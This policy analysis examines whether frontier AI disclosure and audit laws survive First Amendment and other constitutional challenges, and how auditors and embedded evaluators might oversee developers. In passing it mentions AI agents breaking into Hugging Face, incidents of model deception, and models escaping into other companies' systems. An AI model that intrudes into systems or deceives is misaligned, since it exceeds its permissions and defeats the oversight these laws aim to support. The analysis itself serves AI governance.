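The right not to speak covers facts as well as beliefs. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they had raised over the past year had gone to charity. The figure was accurate, but the Court held that being required to state it changed the fundraisers' message, and struck down the rule. A frontier AI developer could similarly object that it wants customers to trust its model, but the state makes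 it publish a document about how the model might contribute to dozens of deaths.

Governments also require companies to disclose information ranging from ingredients to quarterly earnings, and courts leave most of those rules in place. The outcome of a First Amendment challenge usually depends on which test the judge applies.

### The tests for compelled speech

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention those costs, because an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts about his own services. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), courts now require that the disclosure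 be "purely factual and uncontroversial," reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws judged under this test survive.

*Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980) set a stricter, intermediate test when it struck down New York's ban on advertising promoting electricity use. The state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial state interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

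Both tests apply only to commercial speech, which usually means speech that proposes a transaction. Courts also consider whether a statement is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. If a required statement is not commercial speech, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, and the law usually fails.

The Supreme Court narrowed *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice concerned services the centers did not provide and partly because abortion was a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centers to state, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no medical license. The Court held that this notice failed even *Zauderer*'s lenient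 test because California had shown only a hypothetical harm.

A state defending a frontier AI law has no catastrophe to cite, but it could point to the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and to developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities. It could also quote the Court's statement in *NIFLA* that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

Judges disagree about what makes a fact controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's warning about radiation from cell phones carried in pockets. The court acknowledged that scientists disagreed but found no "heated political controversy". Courts later blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in fried and baked food, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. AI developers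 would rely on the later cases, because researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. They could add that the president has called warnings of AI destroying the world a hoax.

### How courts have sorted real reporting laws

In the table, "likely" marks an early ruling on a preliminary injunction.

| Case | What companies had to disclose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (D.C. Circuit, 2014) | Where animals were born, raised and slaughtered | *Zauderer* | Rule survived |
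| *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (D.C. Circuit, 2014 and 2015) | That products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" | *Central Hudson* | Statement struck down |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | How platforms define and moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | The risk that children will see harmful content, and plans to reduce it | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
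| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy | *Central Hudson* | Likely constitutional |
| Same case | Emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| Same case | Climate-related financial risks and the company's response | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

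In the meat case, the D.C. Circuit held that *Zauderer* applies to disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception. This holding matters for safety laws because most of them are not aimed at misleading advertising. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, a minority of judges would still limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception.

The SEC's rule covered companies that used minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, where armed groups were profiting from the trade. The D.C. Circuit objected to the required use of the phrase "conflict free" because it forced a company to tell the public that its products were ethically tainted. Meat labels that named a country carried no such moral judgment. The court left the rest of the SEC's reporting requirements in place and suggested that the government could use companies' filings to publish its own list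 of affected products.

California's AB 587 required social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they dealt with content such as hate speech and extremism. The trial judge allowed this requirement, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Requiring Web Sites to Post and Report Terms of Service Doesn't Violate* (2023). He reasoned that companies only had to identify any policies they already had. He followed the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which had applied *Zauderer* to similar laws in Texas and Florida.

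The Ninth Circuit reversed the district court's decision. It accepted that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, but held that the platform's "opinions about and reasons for those policies" were a different kind of speech (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, 2024). Companies would have had to describe their practices in the state's terms and reveal their views on disputed topics in the reports. X did not appeal over AB 587's separate requirement to publish terms of service, so that requirement stayed in force.

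*X Corp.* also weakens a defense that states might hope to use based on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which made it harder to challenge a whole law before anyone knows how it works in practice. The court found that the required reports raised the same First Amendment issues "in every application to a covered social media company" (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024). A frontier developer could argue the same about a report that every large developer must write.

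The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, plan how to reduce the risk, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The state stressed that the assessments were confidential, but the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment still applied because the state was making companies write them. But the court suggested that a duty to measure and report some other kinds of risk might be acceptable, because its objection was to making companies judge speech. A state defending a frontier AI law should rely heavily on that passage, because assessing whether a model could help with a biological weapon is much further from editorial judgment than assessing whether content could harm children.

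### The climate disclosure ruling

California's climate laws resemble SB 53. SB 261 applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure SB 53 uses to define a large frontier developer. It requires these companies to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risks and how they are addressing those risks. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions.

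Business groups sued over both laws. Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* describes the main dispute. The challengers argued that commercial speech appears mostly in advertising, on labels and at the point of sale, and that a report on a company's website is none of these. The state replied that investing is also a transaction, and that investors and insurers use the reports to price risk.

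On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit accepted the state's argument for some of the disclosures, holding that disclosures of emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy (Scopes 1 and 2) were commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of the figures to product warnings for investors. Companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court also credited studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

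Scope 3 covers emissions by third parties, such as suppliers and customers. The court held that disclosures about these emissions were too far removed from a company's own operations to be commercial speech, and applied strict scrutiny. Companies would have had to collect other firms' data or estimate it from industry averages, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. The court thought voluntary reporting or estimates by the state would be less burdensome, and found no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reports reduced emissions.

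SB 261 failed because it made companies predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their strategy. The court held that California could encourage voluntary disclosure instead, or regulate emissions directly. This reasoning can make a stricter law easier to defend than a milder one. For example, requiring developers to secure their model weights regulates conduct, but requiring them to describe their security measures compels speech.

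The ruling is preliminary and may not last. Judge Mark Bennett, who had also joined the *X Corp.* decision, would have blocked all of SB 253. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* summarizes his view that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. If the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court agreed with him, even a law requiring a company to post a bare number on its website could face strict scrutiny.

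### xAI's suit over training data

The leading First Amendment case about AI disclosures concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Among other things, the summaries must state the data's sources and approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 unlawfully compelled speech, destroyed the value of xAI's trade secrets and was too vague, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

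Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they helped people compare AI models on the market. He seemed inclined to call them factual and uncontroversial, but applied *Central Hudson* anyway because the case had little to do with misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not yet shown that it was likely to (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

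Bernal also rejected xAI's claim that the law was a disguised attempt to correct bias in AI models. xAI had relied on a legislative analysis, but the remarks about bias came from a supporter's testimony and did not appear in the statute. Even so, a sponsor of a frontier AI bill should keep the official record focused on physical safety and leave out complaints about a model's politics.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared skeptical of the company's arguments and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). In a brief supporting California, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that states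 should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products (summarized in the Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*).

Transformer warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The danger is greatest for SB 53, because Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal trial courts in California. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, where judges could follow or reject the ruling. In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote about challenges to similar AI transparency laws as still to come.

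A win for California on AB 2013 may not protect SB 53 either. If the court upholds AB 2013 because customers use the summaries to choose between products, that reasoning will do little to justify requiring reports about models that a developer uses only internally.

### Challenging the safety framework

California would argue that a safety framework describes a company's existing policies for its own product, and the court in *X Corp.* suggested that such descriptions may be commercial speech. The developer picks the tests, thresholds and safeguards and uses its own words. Business customers and insurers can use the document when deciding whether to deal with the company. The burden also looks small because leading developers published such frameworks before any law required them.

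A developer would compare the framework to the report requirement that led a court to block SB 261. Both laws require a company to publish how it identifies and reduces certain risks. A framework must also address "catastrophic risk" as the legislature defines it, so the company has to discuss its product in the state's terms. Part of the framework covers models that the company does not sell.

Most of the framework would probably be upheld, because a statement such as "two outside laboratories test each model before release" reports a fact about the company's own operations. The duty to justify changes is harder to defend, given what *X Corp.* held about a company's reasons for its policies. A state could reply that courts have applied *Zauderer* to an SEC rule that required companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares.

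### Challenging public risk assessments

The most exposed clause in a typical frontier law is the duty to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. Suppose a developer's model report contains these invented statements:

- The model answered 62% of the questions correctly on a test of laboratory work with viruses, and human experts averaged 40%.
- This result shows a material risk that the model could help a beginner build a biological weapon.
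- The benefits of releasing the model justify that risk.

A court would probably treat the test score like the emissions figures, as a measurement of the company's own product. The other two statements look more like the climate-risk reports, because one predicts what a stranger might do and the other is a value judgment. A developer could also compare the risk of misuse to Scope 3 emissions, because both depend on what third parties do.

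The state's best reply is that these laws require a developer to summarize assessments it has already made under its own framework, and leave it free to conclude that the risk is negligible, whereas the climate law made companies produce a new analysis. This is a good argument, but it is weakened by the requirement that large developers have a framework covering catastrophic risk, which means they can hardly avoid making the assessments.

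If strict scrutiny applied, the state could cite Wang and colleagues' findings to show that voluntary reporting has left gaps. It would have more trouble proving that publication reduces the danger, because nobody has measured an effect like the 7% to 8% fall in emissions. A judge might also ask why the company could not send its assessments to state officials confidentially.

### Challenging reports to the state

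Incident reports are much easier to defend because they concern past events, go to an agency and are exempt from public-records requests. Drug makers file similar reports about side effects, and airlines file them about accidents.

Keeping disclosures confidential does not by itself make a reporting requirement constitutional, as *NetChoice v. Bonta* showed. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities send the attorney general the names of their major donors. That case concerned freedom of association, but it shows that a court can examine whether officials need the information they collect. California had seldom used the donor lists to start investigations, and had accidentally published many of them. An AI agency could better defend a requirement to report incidents if it could show that it reads the reports,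 acts on them and keeps them secure.

A developer's explanation of why an incident qualifies is the part of an incident report most open to challenge. For an incident involving deception, the developer may have to state that its model's conduct materially increased catastrophic risk. That statement is a judgment, and it could also help a plaintiff. If the law instead required developers only to describe the event, officials could decide whether it qualified.

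The confidential summaries of risks from internal use are harder to defend than incident reports, because they contain predictions and have no obvious connection to a sale, but easier to defend than published risk assessments, because the state is not changing what the company tells its customers. A state could also argue that the summaries are part of a wider scheme of supervision, which is why courts have tolerated securities filings. The trial judge in the climate case rejected the comparison to securities filings because the climate laws applied broadly to public and private companies, according to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The comparison suits a frontier law better, because such a law covers a handful of companies in one industry.

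### Challenging the ban on false statements

The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. If a developer tells hospitals that outside experts have tested its model for biological risks when no such test took place, the state can penalize the developer without meeting the *Central Hudson* test. For commercial speech, the clause penalizing false statements is the safest of the four.

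But the ban also covers statements made outside sales. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its model poses a serious biological risk. A month later, its chief executive writes a newspaper column opposing a new bill and says that models like his pose no such risk. The attorney general might call the column misleading, and the executive would reply that he was giving a political opinion about an uncertain danger. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements lose protection merely because they are false.

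The exemption covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who sincerely believed what he wrote could still break the law if a judge found his belief unreasonable. A legislature could limit the ban to required documents, advertising, and factual statements to customers, investors and officials. It could also require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Executives would then have more freedom to play down the danger in interviews and opinion columns, where many people hear about it.

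### Drafting disclosures that can survive

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to connect the facts to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. The wording below is an invented example of how a drafter might follow that advice.

| Subject | More exposed wording | Safer wording | What the public loses |
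|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "Assess whether the model poses a catastrophic risk" | "List each biological test, its date and the model's score" | The developer's own conclusion about the danger |
| Outside evaluators | "Explain how evaluators' findings affected the decision to release" | "Name each evaluator and state how many days of access it had" | Any sign of whether the company took the advice |
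| Changes to a framework | "Justify each material change" | "Publish the old and new text together, with the date" | The company's reasons |
| Escaped models | "Explain why the incident increased catastrophic risk" | "Report any unauthorized entry by a model into another company's system" | The company's view of how serious the incident was |

Facts are harder for most people to interpret than conclusions. A score of 62% on a virology test means little to someone who doesn't know what a dangerous score would be. And if a company never has to state a conclusion, it can't later be held to one. Standard measurements would make the facts easier to interpret. SB 253 requires companies to calculate emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an established accounting method, and the Ninth Circuit let the requirement to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions stand. The AI industry has no equally accepted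 method for measuring dangerous capabilities, so a state that prescribed one would have to defend its choice of tests.

**Reporting to an agency** reduces the burden on speech because the company does not have to deliver the state's message to its own customers. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court noted that North Carolina could publish the fundraisers' financial filings itself. A frontier AI law could have developers send test results to an agency, which would publish them with its own view of the risk. The agency would be speaking for the government, and developers would remain free to disagree.

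The public would depend on the agency to understand the information it received and publish it promptly. Under SB 53, Californians will see only anonymized summaries of incidents. An agency could also soften its account to keep developers cooperative. A statute could reduce these problems by setting a publication deadline and listing the facts that officials must publish, with a narrow exception for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

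**Letting developers choose their own definitions** avoids one fault the court found in *X Corp.*, where companies had to describe their practices in the state's language, but it does not settle every objection. The law in that case, AB 587, did not force platforms to define hate speech, yet the court still objected that they would have to disclose a decision not to define it. Letting developers write their own definitions also makes their frameworks hard to compare, and a developer can choose a definition that its models never meet. A legislature could let companies define terms such as "unacceptable risk" but set the definitions of factual terms itself, such as "outside evaluator" or "unauthorized entry."

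**A severability clause** provides that the rest of a law stays in force if a court strikes down part of it. SB 253 has one, but the Ninth Circuit still left the trial court to decide whether the rest of the law can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. The trial court could therefore block the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit approved.

A drafter can make it more likely that part of a disclosure law survives a First Amendment challenge by writing each duty so that it works without the others. One section could require a developer to adopt and follow a safety framework, a second could require it to file the framework with an agency, and a third could require publication. If a court blocked the publication requirement, the developer would still have to follow the framework and officials could still check it. The public would then have to trust those officials, because the duties most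 likely to survive are the ones whose performance outsiders cannot see.

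## Independent audits

An audit is the obvious way to check duties that a developer performs in private, because an auditor can read records that the public never sees. Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Saxena reported in September that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, listed outside auditing among the measures that both large developers and safety advocates favor. The two groups may mean different things by it, since an audit can be anything from a check of paperwork to months of tests on the model.

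### What an auditor can check

Suppose a developer's framework promises that two outside laboratories will test how much every new model can help with biological weapons, and that the developer will add safeguards to any model that scores above 60%.

In the simplest audit, the auditor checks whether the company kept that promise by reading the laboratories' results, comparing the test dates with the release date and interviewing the staff who approved the release. An accounting firm with some technical help could do this. But a company that promised very little would pass easily.

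Judging whether the framework is adequate is harder. The auditor must decide whether 60% is the right threshold and whether the safeguards work, which takes experts in both biology and AI. They need to see the test questions, the model's full answers and the results of attempts to get around the safeguards. They also need standards to judge the company against. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told a December panel that legislators must first define what an audit would measure and by what standards, according to Keith. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

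To judge whether the model itself is safe, auditors would have to run their own tests on a version without safeguards, and probably train it further, because a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and train the model too. They would also need logs of how the company uses the model internally. Even then, they could report only that they had found no danger, since nobody can yet prove that a model has no dangerous abilities. A statute should therefore require findings on named risks rather than a certificate of safety.

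### What the laws and bills require

The federal proposals would use independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to audit developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that audits under the Great American AI Act draft would take place twice a year, but the sponsors' summary gives no frequency. The FRONTIER Act entries describe the July bill.

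| Law or bill | Who must hire an auditor | How often | Who may audit | What the auditor checks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest | Compliance | Unredacted materials, as far as reasonably necessary |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | No schedule | From 2029, only registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | No right of access |
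| California SB 813 | Nobody | No schedule | IVOs that the state designates | Risks of an AI system | No right of access |
| Great American AI Act draft | Large frontier developers | Twice a year, per Tech Times | IVOs licensed by CAISI | Compliance and adequacy | "Sufficient" access |
| FRONTIER Act | Large and very large frontier developers | Yearly, plus ongoing assessment of very large ones | An independent auditor, plus a licensed IVO for very large ones | Compliance, plus adequacy for very large ones | For IVOs, unredacted materials at any time |

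**Illinois** requires a compliance audit. Under the text posted by the General Assembly, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explains any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

Under the act's text, the audit checks compliance with "this Section", which covers the framework, the model reports, the summaries of internal risks and the ban on false statements. Incident reports and whistleblower protections are in other sections. An auditor who learned that a company had failed to report a critical safety incident might therefore have no duty to mention it, unless the company had also broken its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort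 to Regulate Frontier AI* describe the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the whole act.

State officials may not see the whole audit report either. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the redactions still apply. The attorney general could perhaps obtain the full text in an investigation, but requiring developers to file it confidentially would be simpler. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the 30 days begin only when the developer receives the report.

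California regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. Two laws on the subject took their final form on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), requires a state agency to open a registry of AI auditors by 2029. To register, an auditor submits its contact details, certifications, procedures and a description of up to 500 words. Registration involves no test of competence, and the state disclaims any endorsement. The rules for the audit itself are stricter. An auditor may not review its own work, and its report must disclose any material gaps in the access it received.

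Starting in 2029, no "person" may conduct a covered audit without registering. Read literally, this could apply to a watchdog group that checks whether a developer has followed its safety framework, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. Requiring such a group to register before it publishes criticism would raise a serious First Amendment problem, so a court would probably read "audit" narrowly. The legislature could remove the doubt by limiting the rule to paid audits done for the developer.

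SB 813 does more to test expertise. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must write criteria for designating IVOs, including technical skill and independence, and procedures for suspending them. The bill's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire one. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, was the bill's source, according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier version also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the enacted definition of an audit covers only controls needed to comply with state law.

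**The federal proposals** go further because they would make IVOs judge whether a framework is adequate. The FRONTIER Act would require this only for very large developers. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines the standard as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is poorly suited to auditors because they would have to decide, for example, how many medical discoveries would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic. Two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions without either making a technical mistake. The bill would also have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, which IVOs could apply more consistently.

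An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. Fathom (2026) wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, praised the bill but asked for clearer audit provisions, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

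The July bill would displace Illinois's audit requirement. Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in force, so Illinois could keep any part of its requirement that is stricter than the federal one.

### Evaluators inside the company

A developer can train a model, use it internally and start building its successor between two yearly audits. In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei therefore committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators might have caught the attack on Hugging Face sooner, but only if they had been watching logs that OpenAI's own staff were not watching.

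Government inspectors already work on site in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and limits how long each may stay at one site. Federal Reserve examiners work similarly at the largest banks. In 2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks.

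AI evaluators who work at a company's invitation are in a weaker position than either group, because the company can end the arrangement. A statute could let them report directly to a regulator, rotate them between companies and bar developers from removing them without cause.

### Who pays the auditor

Every law and bill in the table that requires an audit lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the result, and SB 813 sets the same condition for IVOs. But an auditor still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. State Representative Doug Fiefia told the December panel that Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits and trying to work out how to prevent this conflict of interest.

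Credit rating agencies have the same conflict. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the ratings that the two firms gave the same corporate bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

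The agencies later gave top ratings to thousands of mortgage securities that failed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Fees were part of the reason, but the agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once. AI auditors could fail in both ways, since they too would be judging rare disasters with untested methods.

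*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides better evidence on remedies, from a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in Gujarat, India. One group kept the usual system, in which each factory hired and paid its auditor. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the usual system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

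The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show whether random assignment alone would have worked. Its repeat measurements would also be hard to copy for some AI audits, because nobody can measure the chance that a model will help a terrorist the way a second engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions. Rechecking suits compliance audits best, because a second auditor can check the same test logs and release dates.

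Random assignment would matter more in AI than in most industries because auditors would have so few clients. If five auditors shared ten developers equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar system, in which a board would assign rating agencies to complex securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the problem, and the SEC never adopted such a system.

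Congress chose milder remedies for company accounts after the Enron scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a committee of the board to hire the auditor, limits how long one partner can lead the audit and bans auditors from selling most consulting to the same client. It also created a body to inspect auditors' work. AB 1405 contains a few similar rules, such as barring an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the developer in the past 12 months. An earlier version in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law bars them from seeking one only during the audit. This is a significant loss because AI companies are likely to pay people with these skills the most.

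### Competence, licenses and immunity

Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them work for developers or used to. Illinois addresses this shortage by letting auditors contract with outside experts. But it also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and no such standards exist for frontier AI safety. An accounting firm might therefore comply by applying its general standards correctly, even if it doesn't understand the safety questions involved.

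Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but it can also guarantee business for mediocre ones. For decades, financial regulations required or encouraged banks and funds to hold securities with high ratings from government-recognized agencies. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued that issuers were therefore buying a "regulatory license" and would pay for a rating even if it contained no useful information. A law that makes developers hire licensed IVOs could create similar demand. Fathom expects competition between IVOs to improve their methods. That would work if developers wanted strict auditors, but a developer that only needs to satisfy the law has reason to pick the most lenient one.

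The government could revoke an IVO's license. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the grounds would include a material failure of independence and obsolete methods, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could work for years before anyone noticed. Officials could find out sooner by having a second IVO repeat a sample of audits without telling the first. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry.

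The Great American AI Act draft would make IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. An organization with $10 million in assets could not pay for a $1 billion disaster, and competent people may refuse the work if one mistake could ruin them. The credit rating agencies' reaction to the Dodd-Frank Act gives some support to the second concern. When the act exposed them to greater liability in July 2010, they refused to let issuers include their ratings in certain offering documents. Sales of new asset-backed securities stalled, and within days the SEC suspended the requirement to include ratings.

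Full immunity goes too far, though, because an IVO would face no liability for approving a model it had barely examined. A legislature could cap damages at a multiple of the audit fee and remove the cap for reckless work, false statements or hidden conflicts of interest. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no immunity for IVOs and says the bill prohibits material misrepresentations in their reports. Auditors would face more pressure to be lenient if a favorable report also protected the developer from lawsuits.

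Developers also have reason to want vague reports. Cooley warns that an audit can become a "roadmap" for regulators and that its findings may be used as evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege. A statute could require specific findings and exclude the report itself from privilege.

### Searches of company records

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest records to the police on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court held that the owner must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker whether the demand was lawful.

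Under an exception for closely regulated industries, officials may inspect businesses without a warrant if the law limits the timing and scope of their searches. The Court said in *Patel* that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. A state could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk, but a judge may hesitate to call the industry closely regulated because the first frontier AI law took effect only in 2026.

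The Fourth Amendment may apply to an audit even if a private auditor conducts it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railroads because federal rules encouraged the tests and gave the government a right to the results. An audit required by statute and reported to officials looks similar.

Illinois's audit requirement is fairly safe from constitutional challenge because the developer picks the auditor, sets the security rules and must provide only what is reasonably necessary. The FRONTIER Act is more exposed because it would give independent verification organizations access at any time and penalize violations by up to $1 million a day. Congress could reduce the risk by letting developers object to an administrative judge and suspending penalties until the judge rules, except in emergencies.

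### Trade secrets and access to buildings

A developer may also argue that an audit takes its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the Environmental Protection Agency planned to disclose the company's safety data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets are property, so disclosing them can require compensation. But whether disclosure was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that Monsanto marked as secret, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew the agency could disclose its data and submitted it anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products, so disclosure was not a taking.

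An audit law should therefore state in advance who will see the developer's secrets and what they may publish. Advance notice may not be enough if the law requires wide disclosure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. A developer would argue that its model is more like raisins than pesticides, and the state would argue the opposite. Illinois largely avoids this dispute by allowing redactions and confidentiality agreements, but these may also limit how much its officials learn.

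Requiring a company to host embedded evaluators could also count as taking its property, because they work on its premises. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court said that reasonable health and safety inspections would generally not be takings when the government makes access a condition of a license or permit. From 1 January 2027, Illinois law will bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. New York has a similar filing requirement. Either legislature could make access for evaluators a condition of registering, though a court might not treat a filing as equivalent to a permit. California would first have to create a registration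 or permit system.

### Giving public power to private auditors

Congress may not let private parties make binding rules for their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers and a majority of miners could set wages and hours for the whole industry. An independent verification organization (IVO) would have the same defect if one group of AI developers ran it and could use it to impose costly safeguards on the others.

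Private bodies may help an agency if officials keep the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company estimated how much money carriers would have to contribute. The Federal Communications Commission could revise the company's estimates and set the final charge itself.

By that standard, a compliance audit is easy to defend because the auditor reports facts and the attorney general decides whether to sue. The FRONTIER Act's emergency referrals are also defensible because the commerce secretary makes the decision. The constitutional risk would be greater if an IVO's finding that a framework was inadequate automatically made the developer liable for penalties. A drafter can reduce that risk by having officials write the standard, review adverse findings and hear the developer's appeal.

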